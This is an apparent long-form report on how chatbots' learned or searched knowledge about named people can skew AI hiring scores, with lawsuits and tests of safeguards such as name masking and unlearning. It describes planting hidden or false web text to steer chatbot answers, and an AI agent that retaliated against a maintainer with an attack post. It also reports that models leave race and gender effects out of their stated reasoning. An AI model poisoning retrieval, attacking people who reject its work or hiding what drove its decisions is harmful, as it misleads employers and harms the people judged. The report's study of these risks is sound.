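In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal. In fact, Hood had reported the bribery and was never charged. ChatGPT was answering without a web search, so the error came from the model. Press coverage of the scandal mentioned Hood, so the model had probably learned to associate him with it but got his role wrong.

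That spring the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. One answer accused Jonathan Turley of harassing a student on a trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy group noyb, which took up his case, searched newspaper archives for a namesake who might explain the story and found none. The crime was apparently the kind of invention models produce when they have little information about a name. The correct details could have come from training text or lucky guesses.

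None of the three men reported losing a job or a loan because of these answers.

### The name filter

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with a few other names, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed the block on that name. It did not explain each of the other blocks, but Hood and Turley had both complained publicly about false answers concerning them.

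The filter matched names, so it also affected other people with the same name. If a recruiter had pasted the CV of a different Jonathan Turley into ChatGPT, the answer could have stopped partway through. The filter did not affect software that used OpenAI's API, which probably included most recruitment products.

A filter of this kind also doesn't stop the model from using what it remembers about a person when it scores them. It stops the model from printing the person's name, which a rating such as 4 out of 10 doesn't include. If Ruth Pellinger got OpenAI to block her name, the old accusation of theft could still lower her rating.

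### Accusations from live search

Connecting a chatbot to the web can correct what it says about a person. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching for information about people, although noyb argues that the false association may remain in the model.

Web search also causes errors. When reporters at The Washington Post asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about Turley, it repeated the accusation and cited the newspaper column in which he had denied it. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot said that Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, had committed crimes whose trials he had covered. According to The Decoder, he lacked the technical knowledge to defend himself.

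The clearest case of a decision based on such an error came in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia canceled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary described him as a sex offender. The summary had mixed up his biography with that of another man named MacIsaac. The organizers later apologized. An American solar company, Wolf River Electric, alleges that customers canceled contracts after Google's AI summary wrongly reported that its state's attorney general was suing it.

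In both cases, people acted on a false statement they had read and could later say what it was, but an employer who sees only a score could not identify a false statement behind it.

### Text planted about a person

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, wrote that it loved him. News outlets around the world covered the story, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, other companies' chatbots gave unflattering answers about Roose. Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection with Bing, wrote "I hate Kevin Roose" at the end of a long rant.

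Roose's explanation, quoted by Longreads, is that the models had learned to "associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot". This is plausible, since models seem to remember short bursts of heavy coverage best. But Roose reported only a handful of answers and did not ask the same questions about a comparable journalist. Asking a model how it feels about someone also invites a dramatic reply. He reported effects on how chatbots described him, but none on decisions about him.

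In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose describes trying to improve these answers. He added flattering text to his website in white on a white background, so that software could read it but visitors could not see it. Within days, some chatbots were describing him more warmly. Companies could not have retrained their models that quickly, so the chatbots must have found the text through live search. He had also planted a claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, which ChatGPT identified as a joke.

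Claims that are false but believable are harder to catch. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own site that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. Few other pages discussed the subject, so nothing contradicted his. A search for most job applicants' names also returns little, so one planted page could dominate what a search tool reports about Pellinger, whether she or someone with a grudge wrote it.

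A model can also memorize planted text if a developer later trains it on that text. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, told Roose that memorized text is "memorialized in the language model".

### An attack written by an AI agent

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post attacking his motives and character, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). At first nobody knew whether the agent's operator, who later came forward, had told it to do so.

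Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog without linking to his side of the story. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed several sentences to him that he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh's site blocked AI tools, and he suspects that a chatbot made up the quotations because it could not read his post.

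Shambaugh feared that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his application and that it would find the post attacking him and repeat it. He did not report that any employer had done this. The danger is greatest with live search, which can return the post as soon as it is online. A model trained later might also learn about the attack, but its training text would probably include his reply and the sympathetic coverage. An ordinary applicant's rebuttal would seldom get that much attention.

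### Where the defamation and accuracy disputes stand

Hood's lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI, but he dropped the claim in 2024. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. His was the first American defamation case against OpenAI to reach a judgment. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. The court also found that Walters had suffered no damage. An applicant who lost a job because an employer believed a false answer would have a stronger case than Walters on both belief and damage.

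Other disputes have ended without a ruling on the main question. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft after Bing mixed his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, who was convicted of plotting to wage war against the United States. A court sent the case to private arbitration in 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta in August 2025 over false claims that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and sued Google that October over other false statements. In Germany, a Hamburg court took a stricter view in September 2025 and ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding.

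European complaints about accuracy rest on data protection law, which requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. Noyb filed Holmen's complaint with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. In an earlier complaint about a wrong birth date, noyb reported that OpenAI had offered to block answers about the person but could not correct the date. The dispute is over whether it is enough to block or outweigh a false association that remains in the model.

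### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in the United States for discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. His main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

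The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's own materials, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A second tool allegedly learns which kinds of candidates an employer disfavors and recommends fewer of them. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

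On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the amended lawsuit against Workday go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held California's discrimination law can apply to Workday because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California. She also kept a claim that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. The ruling means that the alleged conduct, if true, could break the law, but it did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

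In July, the court refused to let Workday appeal early against the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the plaintiffs represent nationwide classes of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company argues there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also argues that each employer decides which features to switch on. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

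Mobley's case involves real rejections, but the parties dispute whether the software contributed to them. The case concerns alleged bias against groups, not knowledge about Mobley from outside his applications. A gap for medical leave is a proxy, but it appears in the application itself. A win for Mobley would not settle whether a model may use what it has learned about a particular applicant.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

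The second lawsuit is mainly about data that applicants did not supply. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold, a recruitment software company, used such data to score applicants from 0 to 5. The alleged sources include social media profiles, location data and records of online activity. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web addresses that included "eightfold.ai". She did not get an interview.

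The complaint mixes up several kinds of outside information. Eightfold's privacy policy, as the plaintiffs quote it, covers information about the applicant, including professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and inferences about a person's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Eightfold also trains its scoring model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates with jobs to learn what successful candidates tend to look like. An applicant might object to being compared with strangers, but the comparison requires no information about her beyond her profile.

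The plaintiffs' most important allegation is that Eightfold gathered outside data about Kistler and used it to score her. They plead this "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for something plaintiffs suspect but cannot yet prove. Eightfold denies it. According to National Law Review, the company says its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Fisher Phillips, a law firm, quotes the company as also denying that it scrapes social media. No published evidence shows what Kistler's score was or whether PayPal relied on it.

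She and the other plaintiffs argue that Eightfold ignored its duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them to lenders or employers. Their case does not depend on proving that the score was biased or wrong. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the law does not cover software that analyzes information applicants provide for an employer's internal use. On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the question as still undecided.

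According to Built In, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the plaintiffs' reading in 2024, when it advised that the law could cover hiring scores built from outside data. The bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the law without it.

### Accuracy, notice and the right to dispute

If the law covers such scores, applicants get three protections that Pellinger would want. The table lists the duties as the plaintiffs in Kistler plead them, and the difficulty each would raise if the information came from a model's memory instead of a database.

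| Duty | What the law requires | Difficulty with remembered knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and gets her permission. | The employer may not know that the model has learned anything about her. |
| Accuracy | The reporting company follows reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". | The model holds no list of facts about her that the company could check. |
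| Dispute | The applicant gets a copy before the employer rejects her because of the report, can ask for its sources, and can have errors investigated. | The score has no listed source, and correcting one answer may not change the next score. |

The law also bars background-checking companies from reporting most negative information that is more than seven years old, other than criminal convictions. A company would have to leave an old accusation against Pellinger out of its report, but a model has no such cut-off.

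Kistler's case may not settle how these duties apply to what a model learned about people in training. If Eightfold wins because it used only what applicants and employers gave it, the court need not consider a model that draws on anything else. If the plaintiffs win because Eightfold gathered profiles from the web, the ruling will concern data that the company can find, disclose and correct. It is also unclear who, if anyone, would count as the reporting company when an employer pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot.

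### What the cases reveal about frequency

A confirmed case proves that an error can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar answers or scores were harmless. The known cases also come from an unusual group of people. Roose, Turley and Shambaugh could write about what happened to them for large audiences, and Holmen learned of the error only because he asked ChatGPT about himself.

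Rejected applicants are much less likely to notice anything. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring, but reports that few applicants have sued. Experts in the article suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, and that such lawsuits are complicated. The small number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that the problem is rare.

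Large numbers in a lawsuit can suggest more harm than has been shown. The 15,000 people in Mobley's age claim chose to join it, and no court has found that the software harmed them. His 100 rejections are hard to interpret without knowing how often similar applicants succeed. If each application had an independent 5% chance of leading to a job, about 0.6% of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. With a 2% chance, about 13% would be. Among millions of applicants, either rate would produce many people with a record like his, even if the software were fair.

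Companies' own tests could provide better evidence about group bias, but the public may never see the results. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their work, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

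## Tests of anonymization and other safeguards

An applicant can rarely find out whether a model's knowledge of her affected her score, so employers and developers have to prevent the effect. The most direct safeguard is to hide the names in a file before the model reads it.

### Masking a short résumé

Suppose Ruth Pellinger's CV reads:

> Ruth Pellinger of Leeds worked as a bookkeeper at Wrzosek Bakery from 2009 to 2015 and at Calder Street Housing Trust from 2015 to 2024. Ms Pellinger halved late rent payments. She received a diploma in accounting from Aldermoor College in 2009. Her referee is Ida Wrzosek.

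The housing association's software could turn it into this:

> PERSON_1, PLACE_1. Bookkeeper, EMPLOYER_1 (small food business), 6 years. Bookkeeper, EMPLOYER_2 (housing association), 9 years. PERSON_1 halved late rent payments. Diploma in accounting, COLLEGE_1. Referee: PERSON_2.

The software begins by finding the names, and it will probably miss some. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, used a tool that finds just over 91% of the items it should. Pellinger's CV mentions seven names. If the tool had a separate 9% chance of missing each one, it would find all seven in about half of such CVs (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, estimate that their software missed 10% to 13% of mentions, more often those of rare names. The association's software might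 therefore find "Leeds" but miss "Wrzosek Bakery", which could be enough to identify Pellinger.

Next, the software replaces each name with a numbered placeholder and stores the pairs in a table. "Ruth Pellinger" and "Ms Pellinger" need the same placeholder, but Cohen and colleagues' software would generally treat "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two people. If the software made the same mistake here, it would credit the fall in late payments to a separate person, PERSON_3, and Pellinger would lose her only listed achievement. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, had a language model list everyone and everything in a text before it replaced any names. This can catch nicknames such as "RDJ" for Robert Downey Jr.

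Someone must then decide how much detail to keep about employers, schools, places and dates. Replacing an employer's name with just EMPLOYER_2 would hide that Pellinger has already worked for a housing association, so the example keeps the type of employer. It also replaces dates with lengths of time, which makes her age harder to guess but hides that she has listed no job since 2024. Deleting numbers altogether can be worse. In one of Deußer and colleagues' examples, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but the model concluded that it had fallen when placeholders replaced both prices.

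The model then scores the masked file, and it may misuse the placeholders. When Deußer and colleagues masked the word "Europe" in a question about which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, the model answered with a placeholder it had made up. A comment on Pellinger could similarly praise a diploma from a nonexistent COLLEGE_2. Even a neutral label can affect a comparison, since Rozado's models slightly preferred "Candidate A".

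Finally, the software uses the stored table to restore the names. If every file calls its applicant PERSON_1 and the software mixes up two tables, Pellinger gets someone else's score. If the software restores the names in a summary before a second model rates it, that model receives the names.

### What masking costs

Deußer and colleagues gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 standard tests, with and without names, and restored the names in the answers before scoring them. The table shows the scores of two of the models on five of the tests. A perfect score is 1.

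| Test | GPT-4o mini, names shown | GPT-4o mini, names masked | Qwen2.5 72B, names shown | Qwen2.5 72B, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MUSR (reasoning in several steps) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
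| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Masking names lowered the models' average scores across all 11 tests by 2.3 to 6.9 points out of 100, but by only 0.3 to 3.2 points when one test, RGB, is excluded. The strongest models lost the most, which Deußer and colleagues interpret as a sign that stronger models rely more on names. The weakest model's scores also had less room to fall, since they were at or near zero on two tests even with names visible.

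The number of names does not explain why scores changed more on some tests than on others. RGB questions contained 79 mentions of names on average and MUSR questions 67, yet MUSR scores barely changed. None of the tests involved applicants, so an employer would have to measure any drop in performance on its own files.

On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better with masking, by up to 8 points. Deußer and colleagues plausibly suggest that names can trigger false associations, but masking can also raise a score by accident. In one medical question, the masking tool removed all but one of the answer options, and the model then answered correctly.

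The style of placeholder affects how well a model performs. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with plain category labels such as [CITY], and 0.52 when the same blank marker replaced every name. Without numbers, an applicant and her referee get the same placeholder, so the model cannot distinguish them. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no consistent difference.

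Masking names can also make a model rely more on the text it receives. Sheikhi and colleagues gave six models conversations and a fact to use in the next reply, such as who wrote a book. They scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the fact. Masking the names raised the score by 0.3 and 1.5 points for the two smallest models and by 3.6 to 5.0 points for the other four. Most models' replies became slightly less natural, losing at most 3.5 points out of 100 for naturalness.

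Part of the gain from masking may come from the scoring, because "Person1" is easier to reproduce exactly than a name with several forms. A more detailed prompt also helped. The smallest DeepSeek model gained 3.1 points from the prompt and 0.3 from masking, while the largest gained 2.1 from the prompt and 4.2 from masking.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

An instruction to ignore race, sex and similar characteristics takes almost no effort to add and requires no changes to the file. In the lending tests, such instructions reduced some gaps and enlarged others. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether the success of these instructions in simple hiring tests carries over to realistic prompts.

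The researchers varied the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest race and gender. Models decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompts contained little else, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less.

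Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer's prompt might contain. Some prompts gave the name and location of Meta, General Motors or Palantir, along with a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 6 and 9. These figures are averages across the four warnings, and some individual combinations produced gaps of up to 15 points. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial ones.

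Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. The commercial models' racial gap disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they also had to select only the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers removed praise for diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests that this praise doesn't explain the gap's direction. Since every prompt contained a warning against bias, the experiment can't show whether the warnings pushed the models toward Black and female candidates.

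The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, followed this up by testing seven models on résumés from the same collection. Their software proposes features that might affect a decision, writes versions of each file with and without the feature, and compares the results. The models favored women and people with Black-associated names by about 3 to 5 points, and mostly left this out of their explanations. In other versions of the test, the models cited race or gender, so reading explanations catches some cases.

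Other studies disagree about gaps by race or gender, but they give little reason to rely on instructions to remove them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences by race or gender in its hiring task. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them. Neither of the two prompt-based remedies it tested worked.

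One possible reason instructions fail is that they leave the information inside the model. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage tests, a model whose decisions were equal still contained such information, and training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer was enough to make it consistently biased.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks also tried to neutralize the information itself, using four openly available models. Let v be the model's list of numbers for one token. The researchers averaged these lists over invented scenarios about Black people and about White people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling to length 1, gives a direction u along which the groups differ. The product ⟨v, u⟩ is a token's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit is

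v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The edit moves every token to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 2 and 6, every token would end up at 4, whatever name was in the file. The researchers made a similar edit for gender and applied both edits at every token in every layer.

The edits typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to below 2.5. They also worked when the name was missing and only membership in a college's alumni network suggested race. Without the edits, the models favored people linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over people linked to Georgetown and Emory. Nguyen and Tan's earlier correction depended on the prompt's format, but this one carried over from invented scenarios to real résumés.

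Setting the position to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. In prompts that had shown no bias, it changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Most employers that rent a commercial model cannot make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and its prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. The edit would probably not remove what a model has learned about a particular person, such as an old accusation against Pellinger, which has no obvious connection with the directions for race and gender. Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

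### Training a model without names

Cohen and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about particular people. They replaced the names of people, organizations, places, products and works in the training text, but kept dates and numbers. They trained models on this text and otherwise identical models on the original.

With 3 billion weights, the ordinary model answered 40.3% of the questions in one factual test from memory, and the model trained without names answered 3.8%. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the model trained without names did slightly better than the ordinary one (49.8% against 46.8%). In another test, where smaller models answered from search results, the one trained without names declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. A recruiter would want a model to have this tendency when applicants' files contain little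 information.

The mentions the software missed may matter more for Pellinger than for a film star. Cohen and colleagues argue that rare names account for little of the knowledge in the training text, and the low scores support this. But the factual tests mostly cover subjects in Wikipedia, so they don't show whether a model learned something about an obscure person whose name stayed in the text.

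The method also has little effect on a model that has already been trained. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its accuracy from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. A model trained on masked text from the start scored 2.9%, and one trained with only half of the detected names masked scored 20.9%. An employer would therefore need a developer to build a new model, and would have to supply any information the model needed about professional bodies or other employers. The largest experiment used 20 billion tokens, and the results might differ with the trillions that developers use for large models.

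The study did not test hiring decisions. Hiding names during training should leave a model with fewer associations between names and race or class, but the training text kept "he" and "she", from which a model can still learn gender stereotypes.

### Making a model forget one person

Developers can also try to remove knowledge of one person from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses Jackie Chan as an example. After successful unlearning, the model would give no facts about him, however someone phrased the question, and would answer unrelated questions as before.

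A common method of making a model forget a person, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make text about that person less likely, which can damage the model's other abilities. In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead instruct one copy of the model not to reveal anything about the person, and train a second copy to respond the same way without the instruction. On a test involving famous people, this method scored 34% higher for forgetting than the next best method.

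The second copy learns to decline questions. Like ChatGPT's name filter, this may do nothing for an applicant's rating.

Unlearning can also hide information without erasing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the personal details of 400 invented people and then applied five unlearning methods. After one method, the model typically gave nonsense when asked for a postcode, but the researchers, who had full access to the model, recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's answers about a person can leave a trace of that person in the model. Neither study tested how models judge applicants.

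Unlearning is also impractical for most applicants. Pellinger would have to discover that the model had learned about her and persuade its developer to remove that information. The developer would then have to do so without affecting what the model had learned about other people with her name.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table separates knowledge about a particular person from group association. Wang and Song tested the safeguard in the first row, a reminder that the applicant is not a famous namesake.

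| Safeguard | Knowledge of the person | Group association | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namesake reminder | Stopped unsupported labels; effect on ratings unclear | No removal expected | May be false; made one model too cautious about gender | Short texts with celebrities' names |
| Masking people's names | Removes it unless the rest of the file identifies the person | Removes what the name suggests | Software misses some names | Short texts with celebrities' names |
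| Masking employers, places and dates too | Removes more of it | Removes more of it | Can hide relevant experience | Standard tests and financial forecasts |
| Instruction against bias | Does not address it | Unreliable in realistic prompts | Almost none | Résumés and loan applications |
| Internal edit | Probably leaves it; untested | Reduced race and gender gaps to below 2.5 points | Up to 3.7 points on a knowledge test; needs access to the model | Résumés, four open models |
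| Training on masked text | Removes most of it | Untested in decisions | Requires a new model, which lacks useful facts | Factual questions |
| Unlearning | May hide it without erasing it | Does not address it | Can damage other knowledge; covers only chosen people | Questions about famous or invented people |

An employer that rents a commercial model can change only the prompt and the file, so it can use only the safeguards in the first four rows. Of these, only masking addresses both influences, and it also allows a blinded comparison like Cuccarese's. An employer that masks names should leave out the namesake reminder, since a placeholder like PERSON_1 has no famous namesake. An instruction against bias could still be useful, because a masked file may suggest the applicant's gender or race by mentioning a women's football club or a historically Black college.

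## What anonymized files still reveal

Masking the names in Ruth Pellinger's CV can fail in two ways. The model may still infer which group she belongs to, for example from her hobbies, or it may identify her from the details of her career. If it identifies her, which is called re-identification, whatever it learned about her in training can then affect its judgment.

### Guessing a group from clubs and hobbies

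In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether models can infer an applicant's ethnic background when neither the name nor the languages listed reveal it. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, for a total of 620. One version was a control with no hints. The other 30 suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, with two versions per group at each of three levels of strength. The hints appeared only in a closing passage about community work, activities and interests, and every version listed English as the only language.

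Nine openly available models read the résumés one at a time and either named a background or answered that they could not determine it. On average, they picked the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right with the most explicit hints, but the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models with the faintest hints, so an audit that used only obvious hints would have missed the differences between models.

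Chen and Xiao kept the languages constant because of an earlier result in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. That study used 4,000 résumés for jobs in Singapore, each with hints of the applicant's gender and membership in one of four ethnic groups. The 18 models tested inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 means no mistakes. The study then tested Gemini 3 Flash after removing one kind of detail at a time.

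| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages were evidently enough to reveal ethnicity. But the researchers always removed them last, so the table cannot show how much the other details reveal on their own. Chen and Xiao's experiment shows that those details are often enough too. This matters because a simple rule can delete a line headed "Languages", but hints in ordinary sentences are hard to remove without cutting the whole passage.

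By contrast, no single detail was enough to identify gender, and the model became more accurate as the file included more activities, volunteering and hobbies. An employer that deletes only the most revealing item may therefore leave several weaker clues that together reveal gender.

People can make the same inferences. When 32 volunteers saw all the details in the Singapore résumés, they scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. Both research teams chose hints that readers would recognize, such as volunteering at a mosque or performing Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance. Many real CVs contain nothing so clear, so Chen and Xiao's results with faint hints are probably a better guide to them.

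### Traces in the wording

Many applicants now use a language model to write their CVs, and the model can leave traces of its own in the text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half of them men's and half women's. Several models turned each pairing into a German CV. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with a shared form, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater".

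They trained a simple statistical program to guess the gender of the deleted name from how often each word appeared. It was right for 87.7% of the résumés by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 82.5% of those by GPT-4o mini and 67.0% of those by one version of Qwen 3, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most reliable clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often under women's names. Under men's names, GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered equivalent and Gemini more often used "Profi". The program was right only 50% to 57% of the time when guessing whether the deleted name was German or Turkish.

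The program had been trained on hundreds of résumés written by the same model, each labeled with the correct answer. A model scoring Pellinger's CV has had no such training and may not detect which word for "specialist" she used. Leininger and colleagues therefore treat these traces as a precondition for bias, not as evidence of it. The names were the only indication of gender in the profiles, so the traces must have come from them. An applicant can avoid these traces by leaving her name out when she asks a model to write her CV.

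People's own wording differs too. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues recorded practice interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They replaced names, cities and other identifying terms in the transcripts with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the candidates on a five-point scale. Median ratings for hireability, general impression and storytelling were between 2 and 2.75 for candidates in India and between 2.75 and 3.25 for those in the UK and Ireland.

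Some of the gap was associated with measurable features of the language, such as sentence length. After adjusting for these, Rao and colleagues still found that British transcripts scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling. They also put different Indian names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest gender, caste and region, and found no robust effect on GPT-4o's ratings. In this experiment, an audit that varied only names would have missed the large gap in ratings of the anonymized transcripts.

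Something other than bias may explain the gap. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Without ratings from human interviewers, it is impossible to tell a preference for British ways of speaking from a real difference in the answers.

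### How a few career details single someone out

A combination of ordinary details is often enough to identify a person, even without something unusual such as a famous employer or a rare prize. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's classic estimate that postal code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

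Pellinger's masked CV gives none of these. The table shows how many other people might share the details it does give, in a country with 100,000 other bookkeepers. All the numbers are invented.

| Detail in the masked CV | Share of those remaining who fit | Others still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Has worked for a housing association | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Worked for a small food business before that | 1 in 25 | 40 |
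| Has a diploma in accounting | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| Spent six years in the earlier job | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Spent nine years in the later job | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |

The expected number of others who match every detail is the size of the group multiplied by the successive shares:

λ = N × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

If matches are rare and independent, the chance that nobody else fits is about e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of other people who fit. Here λ is 0.1, so the chance that Pellinger is the only match is about 90%, even though the software found and masked every name.

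The lengths of the two jobs make her much easier to identify. If the software replaced both with "5 to 10 years", and a third of the remaining people fitted each range, about two other people would match her description and the chance that she was the only match would fall to 11%. The file would still show that she had long experience in both jobs.

Even if these details are unique to her, identifying her also requires a source that connects them with her name. A model with web search could find her profile on a professional networking site. A model without search would have to have learned about her career in training and then recall her name from the facts, which is harder than recalling the facts from her name.

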